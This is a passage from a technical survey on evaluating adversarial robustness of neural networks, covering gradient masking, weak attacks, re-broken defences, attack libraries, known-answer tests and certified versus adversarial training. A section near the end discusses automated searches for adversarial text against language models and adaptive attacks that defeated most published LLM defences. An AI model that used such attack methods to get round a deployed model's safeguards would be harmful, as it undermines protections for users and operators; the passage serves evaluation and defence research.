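| Reported distance relative to d* | Where errors of this size occurred | Reported accuracy if the truth is 50% | If the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% too high | Seven attacks, CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 90.7% |
| 4% too high | Seven attacks, MNIST | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| 9% too high | Seven attacks, worst configuration | 56.8% | 92.7% |
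| 12% too high | Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Two thirds of d* | Relaxed certificate, near the best case | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Half of d* | Relaxed certificate, small ordinary networks | 8.3% | 45.8% |

If a relaxed certificate covered only half the exact distance, a network with a true robust accuracy of 50% would appear to have almost no robustness. The attack errors are far smaller, but still large enough to change the ranking of models whose scores differ by one or two percentage points.

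The result is sensitive to the spread of distances. If they cluster more tightly around the budget, with s = 0.25, the same 4% error in distance raises measured accuracy from 50% to 56.2%. The log-normal shape is also only a convenient assumption, and Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested an estimator built on it and found it too strong. With a measured distribution of distances, the assumption is unnecessary, because the error in accuracy is the share of inputs whose d* lies between ε/(1 + k) and ε.

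Real overestimates are not uniform, as the 43% and 67% errors in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues show. Suppose an attack finds the exact distance on 90% of inputs and overestimates it by 40% on the rest. The mean error is still 4%, and the attacked accuracy in the 50% example is 52.5%, close to the figure for a uniform error. The difference is much greater for individual inputs. If the error were uniform, every vulnerable input that survived the attack would have a d* within 4% of the budget, so testing at a budget 4% larger would expose them all. Here, some survivors have adversarial examples at 71% of the budget, and exposing them all would require a budget 40% larger.

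## How to tell whether an attack was too weak

On small, ordinary networks, a good combination of attacks overestimates the adversarial distance by a few per cent. On networks designed to resist attacks, the error has sometimes been as large as the reported robustness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-examined a defence with a published accuracy of 60.15% under attack. After they fixed a mistake in the test code and ran the attack longer, its accuracy fell to 1% or less.

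Verifiers cannot handle most networks of this kind, so researchers have to judge whether an attack was too weak by looking for warning signs in its results or by testing it on cases with known answers.

### How attacks fail

A gradient attack needs a slope that leads towards a wrong answer. Gradient masking removes or distorts that slope but leaves the adversarial examples in place. The one-input network from earlier, with the margin m(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 3·ReLU(−x − 0.4), shows this. Suppose we round every input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the network. The margin becomes a staircase with a slope of zero on every step. PGD moves by the step size times the sign of the slope, so it never leaves its starting point, and from x = 0 it would fail at every budget. Yet the adversarial distance has fallen slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85, because inputs just beyond −0.85 now round to −0.9, which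 the network gets wrong.

The problem shows up as a gradient made up mostly of zeros, or as an attack that returns its starting point. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a remedy in which the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. With this substitute gradient, PGD on the rounded network goes from −0.5 to an adversarial example in four steps of 0.1.

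Other defences change the input or the network at random on every run, so each gradient is partly noise. If the noise in one pixel's gradient is four times as large as the signal, a single gradient has the right sign for that pixel 60% of the time. Averaging 10 gradients raises this to 79%, and averaging 100 raises it to 99%. An attack that uses one gradient per step often moves pixels in the wrong direction, and its results differ from run to run. Athalye and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several random draws at each step.

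A third group of defences runs a network many times, using each output as the next input. The gradient is then a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or grow very large. If each of 100 passes scaled it by 0.3, the result would be about 10⁻⁵², which single precision rounds to zero.

Masking can also come from a saturated loss, in which very large scores make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. In single precision, this happens at a margin of a little over 100. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate result. If dividing the scores changes the attacked accuracy, the loss was saturated.

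An attack that takes too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, misses adversarial examples it could have found. Accuracy under attack is then still falling when the attack stops, or it changes with the step size. Croce and Hein compared several versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy as the loss, the fixed-step version that most often did best reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Their automatic step rule, with the rescaled margin as the loss, reduced it to 48.53% in the same number of steps.

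Finally, a bug in the code may weaken the attack. For the defence with the published accuracy of 60.15%, the test code let the statistics of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, change during the attack. In another case that Zimmermann and colleagues describe, the attack pushed the network away from its predicted label instead of the correct one. When the prediction was already wrong, this sometimes corrected it and raised the measured accuracy.

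### What happened when others attacked again

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The table lists the cases for which the paper includes both the original and new figures.

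| Defence | Images | Accuracy reported under attack | Re-measured | Obstacle for the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Non-differentiable step |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Non-differentiable step |
| Transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Non-differentiable and random steps |
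| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Randomness |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Very long computation |

Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training alone remained effective. The version by Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at the same perturbation budget of 0.031 as the thermometer networks. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training therefore made the network less robust, probably because the encoding weakened the attack used in training.

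By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned for the defence under test, up from about a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. The new attacks used only well-known tools. In the original evaluations, researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

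In AutoAttack's first large trial, in the same year, Croce and Hein ran the four attacks without adapting them to individual classifiers. They tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10%.

These studies are poor evidence about the typical error because they concentrate on new defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out those that seemed likely to fail for the same reason as another. For most of the models in the AutoAttack trial, which included many variants of adversarial training, the correction was under 10%. An unusual defence with a high score deserves much more suspicion than an ordinary adversarially trained network with a moderate one.

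Researchers now usually test a new defence with AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses, and with an adaptive attack of their own. These evaluations sometimes still greatly overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a randomised defence whose loss had extremely large spikes, which made it very difficult to find adversarial examples by following the gradient. The loss was smooth when the randomness was switched off, and averaging over the randomness was enough to break the defence.

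### The same attack in different libraries

Most people who test a network run an attack from a public library, and implementations of the same attack can differ a great deal. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. Each implementation ran with its default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit a common limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and kept the adversarial example closest to the original image, because many libraries return the last one found.

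The yardstick is the pool of all the attacks tested, with the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. An attack's score, called its optimality, comes from the areas under curves of accuracy against budget, which is equivalent to

optimality = (ε₀ − mean distance found by the attack) / (ε₀ − mean distance found by the pool)

Here ε₀ is the largest of the pool's distances. The means cover the images that the network classifies correctly, and any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. An attack that always matches the pool scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. An attack can score high even when its distances are noticeably too large. If ε₀ is 0.10 and the pool's mean is 0.040, an attack with a mean of 0.046 scores 90%, although its mean is 15% too large.

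APGD, the automatic version of PGD inside AutoAttack, shows how much the implementation matters:

| Data and norm | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 91%, original code | 26%, ART | ART makes five random starts, the original one |
| ImageNet, L2 | 96%, AdvLib | 36%, original code | AdvLib uses the rescaled margin, the original cross-entropy |
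| ImageNet, L∞ | 97%, AdvLib | 39%, original code | AdvLib uses the rescaled margin, the original cross-entropy |

Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but under a fixed limit on passes through the network, they used up the passes that APGD needed to try smaller perturbation budgets. The inventors' own code was among the best on CIFAR-10 but far behind on ImageNet, so choosing it does not guarantee a strong attack.

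Under L∞, the targeted form of APGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The DDN attack led under L2, and σ-zero was well ahead under L0, which counts changed values. No attack reached 100% on any norm, which supports combining several. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on ready-made implementations without checking them first. They also maintain a public ranking.

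The ranking is a good guide to which code to run, but it is weak evidence of how close the best attack comes to d*. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial example, they all get the full score for that image. All the attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could make them all miss it.

Siedel and colleagues had similar trouble when measuring adversarial distances with ART. Its PGD variants and AutoAttack always used the whole budget, even after the network's answer had changed, so the distance they returned was mostly the budget the user had set. DeepFool and two other attacks stopped at smaller changes, but under L∞ their distances varied widely and were often large. Under that norm, PGD in small steps that stopped at the first wrong answer did better on average than any of the ready-made attacks.

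The comparison covered only 20 images and one ordinary network, and without exact distances it cannot show how far off the best attack was. However, AttackBench had a similar result for DeepFool, with ART's version scoring 32% on CIFAR-10 under L2. DeepFool had been the most accurate single attack on that dataset in Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact distances. Their networks were much smaller, so the implementation may not fully explain the difference.

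### Four checks

Several warning signs of a weak attack are easy to check for. Athalye and colleagues list five, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist of common errors. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow such guidelines could still produce a poor evaluation, so it is important to know what each check can miss. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

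#### Accuracy must reach zero at a very large budget

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L∞ budget is 1, the adversary may replace any image with any other. A working attack must then reduce the accuracy to zero. Some well-known code fails this test. In AttackBench, with no limit on the size of the change, one library's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack found an adversarial example for only 43% of CIFAR-10 images under L∞.

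Siedel and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network under L2 with their own pair of attacks, which failed on 4% of images. One of the two attacks could move an image a total distance of 50, in 10,000 steps of 0.005. No two valid CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, so these failures almost certainly come from the attack and not from the network. The study assigned each of these images the largest distance found for any other image.

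Another useful check is to plot the accuracy at budgets in between, since it should fall steadily as the budget grows. But a weak attack can pass this check, because adversarial examples are plentiful at large budgets. On the one-input network without rounding, PGD from x = 0 succeeds at a budget of 2 but misses the adversarial examples at a budget of 1.

#### More steps and restarts must stop changing the result

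The usual procedure is to double the number of steps, then the number of restarts, until accuracy under attack stops changing. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge. For a randomised defence, the number of gradients averaged at each step should also be doubled until accuracy stops changing. Keeping the test short is not a valid reason to limit the attack. As Athalye and colleagues point out, increasing the time it takes to find adversarial examples from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

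An attack's result can stop changing even though the attack has not succeeded. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss plateaued at all seven step sizes they tried, below the loss that APGD reached. Restarts help only if some of the starting points lead to an adversarial example. If the loss is saturated, the attack may not move from any of a thousand starting points.

#### Attacks without the gradient must not do better

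An attacker who knows the network's gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can do. If the weaker attacker succeeds more often, the gradient attack has gone wrong. Three comparisons use this principle:

- Attack a different network and try the resulting images on the one under test. For the thermometer network with adversarial training, such transferred images brought the accuracy down to 67%, while the direct attack had left it at 80%. The original paper contained both figures.
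- Run a search that uses only the network's scores, such as Square Attack, or simply try 100,000 random points within the budget.
- Compare PGD with a single long step. Croce and Hein found that a step size of twice the budget, which is normally too coarse, worked best mainly on networks with masked gradients.

It is best to compare the results image by image, since two attacks with the same success rate may break different images.

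If the gradient attack beats every alternative, the alternatives may be weak too. Random sampling rarely finds an adversarial example when images have thousands of pixels, and adversarial images made for one network often have no effect on a very different one.

#### The attack must fit the defence

The last check requires someone to read the defence's code and work out which part stops the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for a defence that uses a separate detector to reject suspicious inputs. The original attack had ignored the detector. They rewrote the attack to change the classifier's answer while also matching the internal features of an unaltered image, and accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

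Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence, including any preprocessing, with the simplest loss that works. They also found that, in some evaluations, a higher loss did not mean that the input was closer to being an adversarial example, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find one.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* finds that no single strategy worked on all thirteen of the defences it studied, and concludes that adaptation cannot be automated. For the same reason, nobody can be certain that an attack was adapted well enough to a defence. Almost all of the thirteen defences had been published with adaptive attacks and were still broken, so the existence of such an attack is weak evidence that the testing was adequate. Readers can judge much better from a description of what the testers tried and why each attempt failed.

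### An estimate that looks like a lower bound

An attack that passes every check may still overestimate d*. A lower bound close to the attack's distance would show that any overestimate is small. The CLEVER score, m(x)/K, can be computed for networks of any size, but it only estimates a lower bound, because K is an estimate of how fast the margin can fall near the input. To obtain K, the program divides random points near the input into batches, records the steepest gradient in each batch, fits a statistical distribution to these maxima and takes the distribution's upper end.

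Siedel and colleagues computed the score for 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared it with the distances their attacks had found. A score larger than the distance to a known adversarial example cannot be a lower bound. Under L2, 14% to 17% of the scores exceeded that distance, depending on the network, even with the large number of samples that the score's inventors had used. With far fewer samples, the share rose to 37%. Computing the L2 scores with the larger number of samples took between 18 and 33 hours per network, longer than anything else in the study.

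CLEVER did worst on a network trained on randomly altered images. Under L∞, 54% of the scores were too high, and the average score (0.0128) exceeded the average distance of the adversarial examples (0.0102). Siedel and colleagues suspect that this training made the network look smooth at random points, which are the only points CLEVER samples. The true error rates may be higher, because a better attack could show that more of the scores were too high.

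Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the one-input network with rounding, for example, every gradient that the program samples is zero, so its estimate of K is zero and m(x)/K is infinite, although there is an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.85. PGD fails on this network for the same reason. When a gradient attack fails, a high CLEVER score therefore doesn't confirm that the network is robust, because gradient masking can cause both results.

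### Planting an adversarial example

A known-answer test takes a different approach and measures how often the attack misses. The verification competition does this for verifiers, using networks with planted counterexamples. Zimmermann and colleagues do it for attacks, and their method works on networks that no verifier can handle. For each test image, it goes as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and one or more points exactly on its edge.
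2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the inner points and the other for the points on the edge. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Attack the modified network from the original image with exactly the same attack as in the real evaluation. Each edge point is an adversarial example, so a correct attack has something to find.
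5. Try about as many random points as the attack used steps, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. Only the last layer is new, so anything in the earlier layers that obstructs the gradient is still there.

They applied the test to thirteen published defences whose evaluations were all known to be flawed by the end of the study. Eleven of the original attacks failed it. The attack behind the 60.15% figure scored 4% before the repair and 100% after it, with 75 steps instead of 20. The test would also have flagged the original evaluation code for the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which had a pass rate of just 60%.

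Of the two flawed evaluations that passed, one used the attack that aimed at the predicted label. This mistake made no difference in the modified network, where the predicted label is always the correct one. In the other case, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

The test gets harder as the new layer's boundary moves closer to the planted point, because a smaller region then counts as adversarial. On one defence, accuracy had been 32.32% under plain PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, the success rates of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 100%. All three attacks might have passed an easier version.

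The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting and ease it until the attack almost always succeeds, then compare the attack with random guessing. Because the tester adjusts the difficulty to suit the attack, the attack's success rate means little without the rate for guessing. A 98% success rate is good evidence that the attack can search this network if guessing succeeds 5% of the time, but almost no evidence if guessing succeeds 90% of the time.

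The test also gives a rough estimate of q, the share of vulnerable inputs that an attack misses. Suppose 50% of the test inputs are vulnerable, 45% are robust, and the attack misses 5% of the vulnerable ones, as the pass mark allows. Then about 5% of the inputs that survive the attack are vulnerable. This assumes that natural adversarial examples are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has established. The planted points lie in random directions, while a network's real weak spots may be much narrower.

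An attack can fail the test even when its figure is not far off. For four of the thirteen defences, the improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test. However, a failure does mean that the attack could have missed adversarial examples, so its figure should not count as evidence of robustness.

The test works unchanged on most classifiers, because their last layer is linear. Other classifiers need a version of the test with the same kind of final step as the original classifier. Defences with a detector need two versions, one in which the planted example must escape the detector and one in which it must trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both.

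### Why text is harder to search than pixels

Known-answer tests are even more necessary for language models, because the attacks on them are weaker and there are no exact distances to compare with. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two automated search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2, a small language model. They first used brute force to find strings of up to 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) that made the model continue with a particular rare token, roughly a one-in-a-million outcome. They then tested whether the two methods could find any string of the same length with the same effect.

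| Tokens the method could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every case had a solution, so a reliable method would have scored close to 100%. In the same study, these methods had rarely succeeded against a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. That could have looked like robustness, but the known-answer test showed that the methods can fail even when a solution exists. When the researchers attacked models that accept images as well as text, using ordinary PGD to alter the image, they succeeded every time. They set no limit on the size of the changes, but the changes they needed were small.

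The difference arises because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whose effect the gradient predicts well, while a token can only be replaced by a different token. That replacement is a jump to a distant point, and the gradient at the old token may predict its effect poorly. The attacker also cannot take a small step and correct it later. Trying every string is infeasible too, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings.

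Text also lacks an agreed measure of how large a change is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, note that no norm defines a meaningful change to a sentence. They measure closeness in meaning with a second language model, so the permitted region and any adversarial distance depend on which model the tester chooses. They also discuss searches through a finite set of paraphrases. A failed search supports a claim about paraphrases outside that set only if the set covers the permitted region closely enough.

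Later evaluations of defences for language models show the same pattern as those for images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Passing the GPT-2 test would show only that a text search works on targets that about one random string in a million can produce, and brute force can find those too. For rarer failures, nobody can prepare the answers in advance by trying random strings, so a failed search remains hard to interpret.

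## How the choice of tool changes conclusions about models

Most people who measure robustness want to compare models, and a comparison can survive a large measurement error if the error is the same for both. Suppose an attack overestimates distances by a fraction k_A on model A and k_B on model B. The ratio it gives is

a_A / a_B = (d*_A / d*_B) · (1 + k_A) / (1 + k_B)

If the two errors are equal, the last factor is 1, so the ratio is correct and only the distances themselves are wrong. If the errors differ, the attack can put the models in the wrong order, but only when the true lead is smaller than that factor. In Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact distances, the overestimates ranged from 0.3% to 8.8%, which makes the factor at most 1.085. A lead of 9% in average distance would therefore have been enough for the attack to order those networks correctly.

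The same formula applies to certificates, whose errors vary much more. Salman and colleagues found that the distance at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 times the certified radius on some networks and 5 times on others. Certified radii could therefore rank two networks in the wrong order even if one had three times the adversarial distance of the other.

Even an equal error on two models can reverse their order when they are compared by accuracy at a fixed budget ε. Overestimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a fraction k has the same effect as lowering the budget to ε/(1 + k), so the order reverses if the models' accuracy curves cross between that budget and ε. This is rare for an error of a few per cent, because the crossing has to fall in a narrow range.

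### When two intervals overlap

Suppose model A has an attacked accuracy of 60% and a certified accuracy of 20%, while model B has 50% and 45%. A ranks higher on attacked accuracy and B on certified accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between 20% and 60% for A and between 45% and 50% for B, so either model could be more robust.

Which model is more robust depends mainly on A's undecided inputs, which make up 40% of the test set. If more than three quarters of them are robust, A's robust accuracy exceeds 50%, the most B can reach, so A is certainly ahead. If fewer than five eighths are robust, A's robust accuracy is below 45%, the least B can have, so B is certainly ahead. Between those fractions, the order also depends on B's undecided inputs.

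Evidence from other networks favours A. On the MNIST classifier of Tjeng and colleagues, 144 of the 171 undecided images (84%) were robust. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) describes an adversarially trained model much like A. PGD failed to break 77.4% of its inputs, and the best verifiers based on linear programming certified at most 20.9%. A tighter relaxation then certified 76.2%, so at least 98% of the undecided inputs were robust. This reasoning fails if A's 60% results from gradient masking, since most of its undecided inputs could then be vulnerable.

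A model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and its attacked accuracy is an upper bound. These bounds prove that one model is more robust than another only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's attacked accuracy, on the same inputs and with the same perturbation budget and norm. Only a few published comparisons meet this condition.

### Does adversarial training help?

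Adversarial training produces networks that resist the attack used in training, but they may resist only that attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this using the exact distances for their small MNIST network. They compared the ordinary and adversarially trained versions on the 35 pairs of image and wrong digit for which the verifier had finished on both versions.

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
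|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| Mean distance, exact | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

Adversarial training moved the adversarial examples about four times farther from the original inputs. The attack's error was close to 12% on both networks, so the attack alone would have led to the same conclusion. If the training had only taught the network to defeat gradient attacks, the error would have been much larger on the adversarially trained network.

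The factor of 4.2 is less certain than the direction of the effect. The comparison used only ten images and a tiny network, and it left out the 55 combinations on which at least one search did not finish. Over all 90 combinations, the nearest adversarial examples found were at a mean distance of 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. Most of the unfinished searches were on the ordinary network, so its true mean may be lower and the factor higher. In 7 of the 35 combinations where every search finished, the distance shrank after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

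Adversarial training increased the attacks' error on Marro and Lombardi's networks, so the attacks exaggerated its benefit, but by at most about 4%, which is negligible compared with a factor of three or four.

Verifiers with a time limit can have the opposite bias. Bosman and colleagues tested an ordinary convolutional MNIST network and a version adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1. The average gap between the largest budget they could prove safe and the smallest at which they had an adversarial example was 0.016 for the ordinary network and 0.053 for the trained one. Because unanswered queries leave a wider gap for the trained network, comparing only the proved budgets can understate its robustness more. The researchers saw a clear improvement in only one of four robustly trained convolutional MNIST networks, which they attribute partly to the wide gaps.

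The bias can also go the other way. The verifier that Carlini and colleagues used finished more than twice as often on the adversarially trained network under L∞, and they could not explain why. Anyone who compares certified distances should therefore report how many queries the verifier did not finish for each model.

### Adversarial against certified training

The choice of tool matters most when comparing an adversarially trained model with one from certified training. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with two adversarial and six certified methods, tuning all eight with equal care. The table compares EDAC, a refinement of PGD training, with the certified method that had the highest certified accuracy in each setting.

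| Data and L∞ budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | EDAC | 99.58% | 98.95% | about 0 |
| | TAPS (certified) | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0 |
| | TAPS (certified) | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 |
| | MTL-IBP (certified) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
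| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 |
| | MTL-IBP (certified) | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| | MTL-IBP (certified) | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

In all five settings, adversarial training gives higher clean and attacked accuracy, and certified training gives higher certified accuracy. The attacked figures come from AutoAttack for EDAC, and from PGD combined with the verifier's own search for the certified methods. Mao and colleagues judge these two attacks to be similar in strength.

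"About 0" is a rough figure, based on an exact verifier certifying none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. If the verifier could certify 26% of all images in that time, it would still fail on all ten 5% of the time, so the true figure could be well above zero. More importantly, the figure measures what the verifier can finish in 1,000 seconds and provides almost no evidence about how robust the network is.

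We can judge which network is really more robust by calculating what share of the vulnerable images AutoAttack would have to miss for the order to reverse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack broke 36.47% of the test images on the EDAC network, which put EDAC 6.46 points ahead of MTL-IBP. To erase that lead, at least another 6.46% of the images would have to be vulnerable, which means AutoAttack missed at least 15% of all the vulnerable ones. The share is 22% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 26% on TinyImageNet. A single PGD run missed about that share on the small CIFAR-10 networks of Tjeng and colleagues, but AutoAttack's four different attacks should miss fewer on a network with ordinary adversarial training. EDAC is therefore probably more robust in these three settings, although nobody has measured how many vulnerable images AutoAttack misses on this network.

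On MNIST, the leads are under 0.4 points. At a budget of 0.3, the ranking is uncertain because it could change if AutoAttack missed as few as 7% of the vulnerable images.

#### Orders that the figures do prove

The comparison between plain PGD training and TAPS is one of the few that prove which network is more robust. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the PGD-trained network had an attacked accuracy of 93.83%, below the 93.95% certified for the TAPS-trained network. Certified training therefore produced the more robust network on these 10,000 images, even if the attack on the PGD-trained network missed no vulnerable images. The proven lead is only 12 images, too few to show that TAPS would also be more robust on other images.

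A clearer case is SortNet, a network built so that its scores cannot change faster than its input, which makes certificates easy to compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 40.39%. The PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues had an attacked accuracy of 35.93% at the same budget, so SortNet is certainly more robust on this test set. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 54.84% compared with 78.71% for the PGD-trained network. EDAC's attacked accuracy is higher than 40.39%, so it remains unclear whether EDAC or SortNet is more robust.

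#### Why certified training narrows the gap

Certified training changes the network so that verifiers and attacks both work better on it. Mao and colleagues sampled 50 noisy versions of each MNIST image and counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, training on interval bounds left about a third as many switching ReLUs as training with EDAC. With fewer of them, a verifier has fewer cases to split, and a gradient attack has fewer places to get stuck.

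The training also makes interval bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues measure this by replacing the network locally with a linear one, then dividing the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the interval bounds. A ratio near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost exact. Training has to constrain the weights heavily to reach such a ratio, which makes the network less accurate.

A network can have a narrow gap between attacked and certified accuracy without being robust, because the gap measures only how precisely we know its robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network trained purely on interval bounds had an attacked accuracy of 56.10% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%, a gap of 0.11 points. MTL-IBP had a gap of 3.28 points, but it is the more robust of the two because its certified accuracy of 64.41% is higher than the other network's attacked accuracy.

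MTL-IBP reaches this compromise by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP

One way to train a network is to minimize a weighted sum of the loss on inputs from a PGD attack and the worst loss that interval bounds allow. Melis and colleagues use a similar sum in their method, AD-CERT, but replace the first term with one that trains the network to give the same output on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on clean ones. On TinyImageNet, they trained the network with eight weights for the interval term, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean and attacked accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply. A developer who chose the weight by attacked accuracy would therefore pick a much smaller one than if they chose it by certified accuracy.

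#### A reversal between two certified methods

The two tools can also lead to different conclusions about methods of the same kind. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which trains the network to match the teacher's internal features instead of its output. They used the same teacher, training code and verifier for both.

| Data and budget | Method | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
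|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | CC-DIST | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-DIST | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | CC-DIST | 32.66% | 23.57% |

At 8/255, AD-CERT is ahead in both columns, and the intervals overlap by only 0.09 points. In the other two settings, the columns rank the models differently, and it is unclear which model is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 10.17% of the test images are undecided for CC-DIST. It is certainly ahead if more than 84% of those undecided images are robust, and certainly behind if fewer than 53% are.

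AD-CERT's certified lead also depends on the set-up. CC-DIST's developer reported 64.60% at 2/255, almost five points more than the same method achieved in this comparison, and Melis and colleagues think the teacher is the main difference. AD-CERT's lead over the reported figure is about half a point. Mao and colleagues found similar problems across the field. Papers on certified training often quote a rival's published figure even though it was obtained with a different verifier and time limit. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, according to published figures, the best newer method left 8% fewer images uncertified than training on interval bounds alone. After Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods and tested them with the same verifier, the advantage was 2.5%.

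### Verifiers that suit one network and not another

As in the earlier example of the cancelling pair of ReLUs, a relaxed verifier's bound depends on the network's weights as well as the function the network computes. Certified training exploits this by moving the weights towards values for which one relaxation is accurate. According to *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), a network trained to minimise the bound from one relaxation gets good certificates from that relaxation. The paper calls networks not trained for the verifier "foreign networks".

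Maleki and Adibi give an example with two MNIST networks, which they tested at an L∞ budget of 0.1. Both networks have the same architecture, with 500 hidden units, but Grad-NN was trained using a bound from semidefinite programming and LP-NN using one from linear programming.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the linear verifier | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by the semidefinite verifier | 88% | 88% |
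| Not broken by PGD | 90% | 88% |

Judged by the first row alone, LP-NN looks almost twice as robust as Grad-NN. The other two rows put the true robust accuracy between 88% and 90% for Grad-NN and at 88% for LP-NN, so nearly all of the 40-point difference in the first row comes from the verifier. The semidefinite verifier gives a fairer comparison because neither network was trained with it, although Grad-NN was trained with a related method. But it is far slower, averaging over five hours per image.

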